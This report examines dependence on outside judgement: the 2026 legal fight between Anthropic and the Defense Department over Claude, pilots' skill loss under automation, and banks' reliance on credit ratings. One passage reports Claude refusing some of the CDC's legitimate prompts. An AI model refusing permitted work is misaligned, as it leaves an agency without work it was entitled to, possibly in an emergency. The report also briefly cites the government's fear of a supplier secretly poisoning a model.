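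The judges in the second lawsuit wrote that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Accounts of individual operations are less certain. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), on the conservative news site RedState, Anthropic filed media reports with the court linking Claude to the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Such reports cannot establish what Claude contributed, or whether people could have done the same work without it.

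### How the agreement broke down

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons by email. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

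On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. According to an account that the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

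Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave those that needed to phase it out, such as the Defense Department, six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

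The two sides still kept talking. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, wrote in a memo that Anthropic was hostile and posed an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the judges weighed one company's financial loss against interference in the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Final rulings followed in August and September.

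| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate how a product works |
| Bad motive needed | In effect, yes | No |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by two votes to one |

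Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose such sweeping penalties without legal grounds.

The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic meant well but found "ample support" for the department's fears. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as reasoning that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of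 Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws. Together they leave the Defense Department free to remove Claude and to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it, while other agencies may still buy from the company. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

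### What a supplier can control

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that contradicts this, and the government did not rebut it. Once a model is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what staff type into it. The model does not change by itself either. To update it, the department has to install a newly trained model in its place.

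The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a new model that it had secretly "poisoned".

| How a supplier can influence its customer | What Anthropic could do at the Defense Department |
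|---|---|
| Set terms of use | Prohibit two uses by contract, but not enforce this technically or see whether the department complied |
| Train a model to refuse some requests | Do so before delivery, after which the department and cloud companies test the model |
| Alter or switch off a model in use | Nothing, because it had no access |
| Decide what the next model is like, and whether to sell it | Everything, though the department could reject the model |

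The appeals court relied mainly on the second row. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Katsas reasoned that this deliberately manipulates how the product works. But every developer decides what its model will refuse, and Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. So on the majority's reading, the department could probably exclude many AI suppliers if it had a contract dispute with them.

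A supplier's restrictions can unintentionally get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to resolve the problem. But in an emergency, an agency may not have time to wait for the supplier to deal with such refusals.

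Most businesses have less protection than the department did. A company that uses a model over the internet normally relies on its supplier to run it, so the supplier can change the model or cut off access. The department had arranged to keep control of the models it received and could in principle have continued using them after the talks failed, but it chose to stop.

### Each side's claim to its own judgement

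The government argues that a supplier must not be able to overrule the people who command the armed forces. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Elected leaders answer for military decisions in a way that Amodei does not. Someone who depends on a supplier's permission may also be unable to act on a conclusion the supplier rejects.

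The department gave two examples. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to call a supplier during an attack. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned another contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. The record does not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else.

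Anthropic's case also concerns judgement. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but he argued that his company understood its models' weaknesses and should not sell the models for work they could not do safely. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer states how much weight a plane can carry, and air forces do not usually call that limit a veto, even when they disagree with it.

This comparison supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, and its developer knows things about it that the customer doesn't. How far a government may watch its own citizens is mostly for the law to decide, though Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. A company that thinks the law is out of date can decline to take part, but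 voters did not choose it to write the rules.

Both sides could have kept their independence by parting. Amodei had offered to help with that, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers. The penalties went further and may make the department's own judgement worse. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate among those who understand the technology best. A supplier that fears exclusion has a reason to keep quiet about its model's weaknesses, which the department needs to know about to check the model's work.

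### How hard Claude was to replace

Civilian agencies cut off access quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. At the Department of Health and Human Services, managers told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an organisation with an exit plan would already have done.

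The Defense Department gave itself much longer, 180 days, which ended on 1 September. On 25 September the Associated Press wrote that the ruling allowed the department to "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests that the removal was unfinished. These are weak evidence that Claude was hard to replace, because officials may have picked six months as a round number and the lawsuits could have slowed the removal. However, Lin noted that the government had shown no harm to national security during the more than five months in which her injunction blocked some of the measures.

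Anthropic pointed out that the phase-out was contradictory, because the department was calling the company's products a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying them. The department may have needed Claude more than it admitted. Lin preferred the explanation that officials did not really believe in the risk and wanted to make an example of the company. Whichever explanation is right, the evidence in her order includes no measurement of how much slower or worse the department's work would have been without Claude.

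The effects on private companies are better documented. Defence contractors began to assess their reliance on Claude, and many looked for a way to end it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. Trade associations told the court that some of their members would have to re-engineer the products they sell to the government. These groups supported Anthropic, so they had an interest in stressing the disruption.

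Contractors also had difficulty working out where Claude had been used. A firm may have used it to write part of a program that contains no AI, and the trade associations complained that they had no clear guidance for such cases. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's note, reports that Justice Department lawyers gave some guidance in court. They said the designation at issue before Lin would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Department of War could therefore have excluded Anthropic as a supplier and still have depended on code that Claude had written.

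### A new model and the same staff

In his order, Hegseth promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". A new supplier may offer better terms and a better model, but switching to one does not restore skills that staff have lost.

In an invented example, 20 intelligence analysts each read 50 intercepted messages a day, or 1,000 in total. Their command brings in a language model to read and summarise the messages, and moves 15 of the analysts to other work. If the command then bans the model, the remaining five analysts can read only 250 messages a day. A replacement model brings the total back to 1,000, but the command still has only five people who could read the messages without a model, and they may be badly out of practice.

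The five analysts also have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Perhaps they had learned to check whether the old model had confused two villages with similar names, but the new one misreads dates instead. Until the analysts discover this, they will catch a smaller share of the new model's errors than they did of the old one's, even if the new model makes fewer.

The department can check its models to some extent. It and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work and without Anthropic's supervision. The testers compare the model's answers with earlier results and with human responses. The comparison with human responses needs people who can do the task well without AI. If analysts stop practising, the department will gradually lose the standard it uses to test every supplier's model.

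None of this shows that military analysts have lost skill, since the courts examined contracts and motives rather than how well anyone works without AI. Using several suppliers would protect the department from a dispute with any one of them, and their models might make different mistakes. But a person would still have to examine the image when two models disagreed about what twelve trucks were carrying.

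### Who follows a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people respond to AI advice in a security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was, and measured how much each participant already knew about AI.

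People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Whether people followed the advice also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be.

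The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on whether they identified an aircraft correctly, so trained officers may behave differently in real operations. The researchers also could not randomly assign people a level of knowledge about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways, such as education. The sample is large and varied enough to take the pattern seriously, but the study does not show that teaching someone about AI would move them along the curve.

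If it did, an introductory course could make matters worse at first. An officer who had never used a language model might be suspicious of its account of the trucks by the river, then trust it too much after a day's training. The department could test this by giving officers some wrong suggestions before and after the course and counting how many they accept.

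## Airline pilots: keeping a skill that automation has made rare

Airlines need to know how well their pilots fly without automation, because an autopilot can disconnect and a pilot must then take over within seconds. As early as 1996, the US regulator's experts reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation. Airlines can also use simulators to measure what pilots can still do, so aviation has tried more remedies than most trades and has better evidence about them.

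### What the crew of Flight 447 had to understand

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Two co-pilots were flying the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic while the captain rested. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, and everyone on board died.

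The aircraft was in steady flight when the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilots needed to realise that they had lost little more than their airspeed readings, and to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings came back, which took about a minute at most. They noticed the loss, but neither called for the relevant procedure, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up.

They also needed to foresee what a climb would do. Near its maximum altitude, an airliner can climb fast only by losing speed. In less than a minute the aircraft was stalling, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The computers that normally prevent a stall had switched to a mode without that protection, but the pilot flying may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for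 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

Several causes had nothing to do with lost skill. The manufacturer and Air France already knew that the speed probes could ice up, and the airline had modified the first of its aircraft two days before the accident. No message on the screens clearly showed the crew that the speed readings differed. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, kept disappearing and coming back, and at times it pointed upwards. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. That warning later stopped and started because the system discarded its measurements when the indicated speed was very low.

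It is also doubtful that the co-pilots ever had the skill they needed. Neither had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude, so they lacked the skill at least partly because they had never learned it. An internal Air France review had found that flying skills among long-haul pilots were sometimes poor, which would fit skill erosion, but the review was not about these two men. The accident better illustrates what people must do when automation stops than how automation erodes skill.

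### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and all had learned to fly on basic instruments. Only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off.

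The pilots had retained their manual control skills well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 cases with the autopilot on, five of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and five of 48 when flying by hand without it. A difference that small could be due to chance. Their worst result came after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown versions.

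The pilots had more trouble when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. They then had to navigate with radio beacons and a chart, a skill they had all learned but none still practised. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon. But seven misplaced the point where they had to give up the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

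The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the crew.

| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Altimeter lagged | Heading was wrong | All airspeeds were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was amiss | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed off course or altitude, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
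| Worked out the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

The airspeed failure resembled the one on Flight 447. All but one pilot followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Most then lowered the nose, which the crew of Flight 447 had failed to do. Half the pilots set off no more than two warnings before they had the problem under control, while the others set off between four and 13.

The same pattern appeared before the modern cockpit. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but their grasp of procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had got significantly worse.

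However, Casner's team did not test its pilots before their years of automated flying, so it inferred the decline from the fact that they had once been trained. The second pilot in the simulator was also told not to point out mistakes, whereas a real colleague would do so. Perhaps few crews will need to navigate by beacon, but crews will still need to recognise a broken altimeter.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep the skill, though better pilots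 may simply concentrate better.

Ten years later, *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the US regulator, examined the same question. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with 16 who had been away for six months to two years. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates appeared to fade sooner than planning or communicating. Pilots also tended to forget how the automation worked, while their knowledge of basic flight control held up better. Half of the pilots struggled to program and verify a holding pattern, and those who were flying regularly had no clear advantage, so time away was not the only cause. With so few pilots, these results are suggestive at best.

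### Hand control needs practice too

German research indicates that pilots need to keep practising hand flying after they have learned it, although Casner's results might suggest otherwise. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots follow a radio beam down to the runway without autopilot or flight director. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits used in a licence test, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6.

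The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice was only one possible explanation. Haslbeck and Hoermann then tested 126 randomly selected pilots for *Flying the Needles* (2016). They included captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, which let them separate the effects of rank and schedule. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or years since flight school.

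The disagreement with Casner is partly about standards. Casner's team counted pilots as off the beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck's group used the stricter licence limit. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, and people who doubt their own flying may not volunteer. The airline scheduled nearly all of Haslbeck's first group. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, likewise found that 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. Together, these studies suggest that without practice, pilots' hand control becomes less precise but remains usable, while their performance on the thinking tasks suffers more seriously.

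### Why this matters at a desk

Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight, rely on it and update it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". A purchasing officer does similar work when she tracks a supplier's deliveries, its finances and the price of steel. Her job involves almost nothing like the hand-flying skills that pilots keep for years. If office skills fade as pilots' skills do, the work that offices have handed to AI is the kind people forget soonest, and even experienced staff will not remember how to do it for long.

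When instruments failed, almost every pilot noticed that something was odd, but in the altimeter and heading failures about a third did not look at the other instruments. All five who failed to check the second altimeter left their assigned altitude. An officer may likewise think that a summary looks strange and still approve it. A firm that wants to know how well its staff can check summaries has to see whether they open the records, as well as whether they have doubts.

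None of these researchers tested office workers, and flying differs from desk work in its pace and physical demands. But pilots found it hard to follow a plan, compare sources and notice when a figure could not be right, and these tasks are closer to an analyst's work than manual control of the aircraft is.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

In January 2013 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned airlines that manual handling errors had increased and that constant use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. In a later notice, the FAA asked airlines to include manual flying in their operating policies, ground training and proficiency checks, and listed Casner's study as related reading.

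The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives the fullest advice. Both pilots should always know where the aircraft is and where it should be, and both should be fully capable of flying it there by hand, although only one controls it at a time. Airlines should identify suitable occasions for manual flying on ordinary flights, so that pilots do not depend on the simulator for practice. The guidance is not binding, but it describes one way to meet binding training requirements. Practice has been less uniform in Europe, where the regulator, EASA, found that some airlines required full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever they could.

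Airline pilots also return to the simulator for regular training and checks. They rehearse failures they may never face on a real flight, such as the loss of an engine or a faulty instrument. Pilots at the airline in Haslbeck's first study had these sessions four times a year.

The best evidence for these measures is that pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately. But Haslbeck and Hoermann found this by comparing pilots with different schedules, not by comparing airlines before and after a rule change. By early 2016, three years after its first notice, the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more than before.

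The evidence on simulator sessions is mixed. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's study had as many sessions as the first officers and still did worse, which suggests that a few sessions a year cannot replace everyday practice. However, the captains' last two sessions had focused on command decisions, while the first officers' had focused on manual flying, so sessions on manual flying might have helped the captains more.

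Rehearsing failures does not seem to prepare pilots well for unfamiliar ones. In Casner's study, the seven pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse a few well-known faults. After Flight 447, the BEA had similarly criticised training exercises as repetitive and familiar to crews, and recommended that instructors introduce surprise.

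Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots also avoid the manual flying that regulators want them to practise, because airlines monitor flight data and the pilots do not want to trigger an alert. A manager in an office who tracks output could easily discourage practice in the same way, without meaning to, because an employee who works without AI for a day will look slow.

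### What an office would have to build for itself

Surgeons have proposed borrowing from aviation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that trainees keep the ability to work without AI and that hospitals test this ability periodically. Hospitals can build on existing licences and supervised training, which most offices lack.

An office could make a rough simulator out of its old cases. The furniture maker could give its purchasing officer the letters and delivery records from a dispute that ended two years ago, ask her for a recommendation without AI, and compare it with what happened. This would show whether she can still spot a supplier that is short of cash. It would test her judgement less well, because a sensible decision can turn out badly, but a colleague could question her reasons.

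The consequences of failing are harder to copy. A pilot who fails a check has to retrain before carrying passengers again, but an office worker who did badly on an old case would probably be back at work with the AI that afternoon, because no regulator requires otherwise and there is work to do.

Offices also lack a clear signal that the AI has failed. When an autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds and the crew knows it has to fly, but nothing alerts staff when a language model misreads a contract. Working without AI prepares people for the day the system is unavailable, but it gives them no practice in noticing its mistakes. For that they need exercises that hide a mistake in the AI's output, as Casner's team hid faults in the instruments.

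Office staff may need far less practice than pilots because they have more time to respond. The crew of Flight 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft was in serious trouble, whereas the purchasing officer has days to answer a letter and can ring a lawyer. She can be slow and out of practice as long as she can recognise a problem and knows how to work through it.

An organisation can also use AI for only part of a task. Schooling (2026), in *Who's Flying the Plane?*, a blog post on personnel management, recalls a 1997 talk by Warren Vanderburgh, a captain at American Airlines. He described three levels of automation, from hand flying through the autopilot to the full flight computer, and taught pilots to step down a level when the situation called for it. The purchasing officer could similarly let AI look up what a clause means but read the supplier's records herself. Schooling adds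 that new staff who have never done the work by hand have no lower level to step down to. Casner's pilots had all mastered hand flying first, and the researchers warned that their findings might not hold if airlines cut back that early training.

### What a week without AI costs

The quarterly week without AI that BCG's David Martin recommends takes up one week in 13, or about 8% of working time, but the firm does not lose 8% of its output, because people still work during that week. If staff with AI work s times as fast as they did before they had it, and u is their present unaided speed as a share of that old speed, the loss is

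(1 ÷ 13) × (1 − u ÷ s)

| Speed with AI, compared with before | Output lost if unaided speed is unchanged | Output lost if unaided speed has fallen by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 times | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 times | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 4 times | 5.8% | 6.2% |

At the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff estimated, a department of 100 people would lose two or three people's work. This loss grows as AI improves and as people get slower without it, so it is largest when staff are most dependent on AI. The formula leaves out any mistakes that the AI would have prevented.

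The firm can spread the loss by having a thirteenth of its staff work without the AI each week. If everyone stops using it in the same week, output that week falls by a third, again assuming the AI raises output by 50%, but the firm learns whether it could carry on after losing its supplier. Staggered weeks cannot test this, because anyone who gets stuck can ask a colleague who still has the AI.

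Martin's suggestion, as The News International reports it, is not supported by a trial. The nearest evidence, from the Polish endoscopy clinics, is discouraging. Doctors there did almost half of their examinations with the AI off, far more than one week in 13, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Casner's findings on wandering thoughts suggest that how people behave while the system is on may matter more. Martin also advises people to challenge the AI's answer with awkward questions, which is less disruptive than a week offline and can be done every day.

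The timing of the week is also a guess. It leaves 12 weeks between practice periods, and the pilots in Mengelkoch's study had lost much of their procedural skill after about 17 weeks. Half a day every fortnight would take 5% of working time and, assuming the same 50% gain from AI, reduce output by about 1.7%. It would also shorten the gap to two weeks, though half a day may be too short for a task that takes several days to think through.

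A large employer could find out which works better by randomly assigning teams to practise for a week each quarter, for half a day each fortnight, or not at all. After a year, everyone would try to solve the same unfamiliar old case without AI, then another with an AI summary containing a serious error. Asking staff whether they felt sharper would not be enough, because Lubold and colleagues found that what pilots thought they had done could differ from what they did, and Gillen's pilots rated their own flying more highly than their results justified.

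## Banks and credit ratings: rules against relying on outside judgement

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from triple-A, for the safest debts, through several lower "investment grade" levels to "junk". An investor who buys a bond because of its rating relies on the agency for expertise and interpretation. If the investor's rules tie the purchase to the rating, the agency also supplies much of the judgement.

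Aviation regulators asked airlines to keep pilots in practice. Financial regulators had a harder job, because their own rules had encouraged banks and investors to depend on ratings. After the 2008 financial crisis, they tried to undo this.

### How ratings replaced analysis

Ratings save a lot of repeated work. If 500 investors are considering a bond, one agency can study the borrower for all of them, and a small pension fund gets an analysis it could not have afforded on its own.

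American regulators began writing ratings into their rules in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, began using ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. Around the same time, the agencies started charging the borrowers whose bonds they rated instead of the investors who read the ratings.

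Capital rules later gave banks a direct financial reason to follow ratings. Under a 2001 US rule, a bank needed $4 of capital to absorb losses on $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for $100 of triple-A securities made from such loans. The bank did not have to show that it agreed with the rating, and its own analysis could not lower the requirement further.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates policy among finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, later argued that such rules had done harm. They had given ratings an official "seal of approval" and so reduced the capacity of banks and investors to assess credit themselves, according to the FSB (2010). This is the opinion of people who supervised these firms, not a measurement of skill, and it doesn't distinguish firms whose analysts lost the skill from firms that never hired analysts.

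### When the ratings failed together

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. The bank that assembles it divides it into slices. Investors in the top slice are paid first, and those in the bottom slice bear the first losses. Agencies could therefore rate the top slice triple-A even when the home buyers had poor credit. Before the crisis, 80–95% of a typical security made from such risky loans was rated triple-A.

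Banks then pooled the lower-rated slices of many such securities and sliced the pool again to create collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, CDOs created new demand for slices that were otherwise hard to sell. Much of a CDO could be rated triple-A as long as the slices inside it were unlikely to fail together.

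In an invented example, a CDO holds ten slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the CDO's own top slice loses money only if more than three of the ten fail. If the failures are unrelated, the top slice has about a one in 1,000 chance of a loss. If all ten depend on national house prices and fail together, the chance is one in 20. An analyst who judged each of the ten correctly could still be wrong about the top slice's risk by a factor of about 50. Many real CDOs were exposed to this risk of joint failure because most of the mortgages behind them dated from 2005 and 2006, when house prices were near their peak.

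The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report, found that Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A in that period, according to the Commission's final report. Only six private-sector companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010. In 2006 alone, Moody's gave it to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year, and cut 73% to junk.

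Downgrades forced holders to sell, even though a downgrade is only a change of opinion and does not itself cause a loss. Many funds could hold only highly rated securities, and many contracts required a borrower to hand over more collateral after a downgrade. Holders sold the same securities at the same time, which pushed prices down and caused losses elsewhere. Investors who thought they had spread their money across many securities had relied on the same few opinions for all of them, so their errors were correlated.

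The agencies also had a conflict of interest, since the banks that assembled these securities paid for the ratings and could shop around for a generous one. A subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue doubled from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. It concluded that they had let Wall Street influence their analysis to make more money. Honest agencies might have made fewer mistakes, but investors without analysts still could not have detected the remaining mistakes.

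### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review every regulation that relied on credit ratings. The agencies had to replace the references with whatever standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate, though banks could still buy and read ratings.

The FSB's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) extended the idea to other countries' use of credit rating agencies (CRAs). Under the principles, authorities should remove ratings from laws and standards wherever possible, but only after finding a safe alternative. Banks and investors should assess credit risk themselves, employ enough people with the skills to do so, and publish how they use ratings. They could still use a rating as one input among several, but the FSB objected to mechanical reliance, in which the rating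 alone determines what a firm does.

Alternatives to credit ratings were hard to find. US regulators based some capital requirements on the country risk classifications of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which replaced one outside opinion with another. The SEC came closer to what the FSB wanted by letting brokers decide whether certain securities carried minimal credit risk, provided they followed a documented procedure. Brokers could consider market prices, default statistics and outside assessments, but had to reach their own conclusion.

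### Why small institutions fell behind

When the FSB (2014) reviewed progress, all its members had listed the references to ratings in their rules and drawn up plans. The United States and the European Union had gone furthest. Very few countries had proposed other standards of creditworthiness, and the FSB expected most firms to miss the end-2015 deadline for adopting them. Almost all central banks still used ratings in some way. Private contracts, investment mandates and firms' internal limits also still relied on ratings, and changing regulation does not automatically change these.

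Large banks and insurers usually had their own analysts and models, but small pension funds and securities firms did not, and they struggled to pay for them or to find people with the right expertise. In an OECD survey, every pension fund used ratings, and more than 90% had formal investment guidelines requiring staff to do so. The funds gave the lack of suitable alternatives as the main obstacle to relying less on ratings. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that a fund that had never analysed a bond could not start just because a regulator had removed references to ratings from the rules.

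The FSB recognised that ratings give small investors economies of scale, and recommended clearer guidance for them. It also warned against replacing ratings with one or two market prices, because firms that all watched the same price would again act together. Ravi Menon, who chaired the committee overseeing the review, said in a statement released with the review that the aim was to promote sound judgement, not to eradicate ratings.

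The review is good evidence about rules and plans, but it didn't test whether anyone had become better at assessing credit. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, kept ratings in its rules for countries that allow their use, but required banks to check them through their own due diligence.

### Effective challenge

US regulators took a different approach to the mathematical models banks use to price loans and estimate losses. They accepted the models but wanted somebody in each bank to be able to argue with them. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

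Challengers need the right incentives, competence and influence. They should generally have no part in building or using the model, and gain nothing if it passes. The bank can also tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowledge of the business as well as of statistics. Influence means having the authority to restrict a model and the backing of senior managers. A lending officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans may be highly competent but has the wrong incentives. An outside professor has no such stake, but may lack the influence to change anything.

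On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, including the expectation that challengers have expertise, independence and standing. Much of the rest is looser, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the earlier guidance.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
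|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models bought from a supplier | Validate and monitor them, keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, and plan for losing the supplier | Understand, validate and monitor them |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Expressly outside its scope |
| Bank that does not comply | Examiners long treated the guidance as binding | No criticism from supervisors for that alone |

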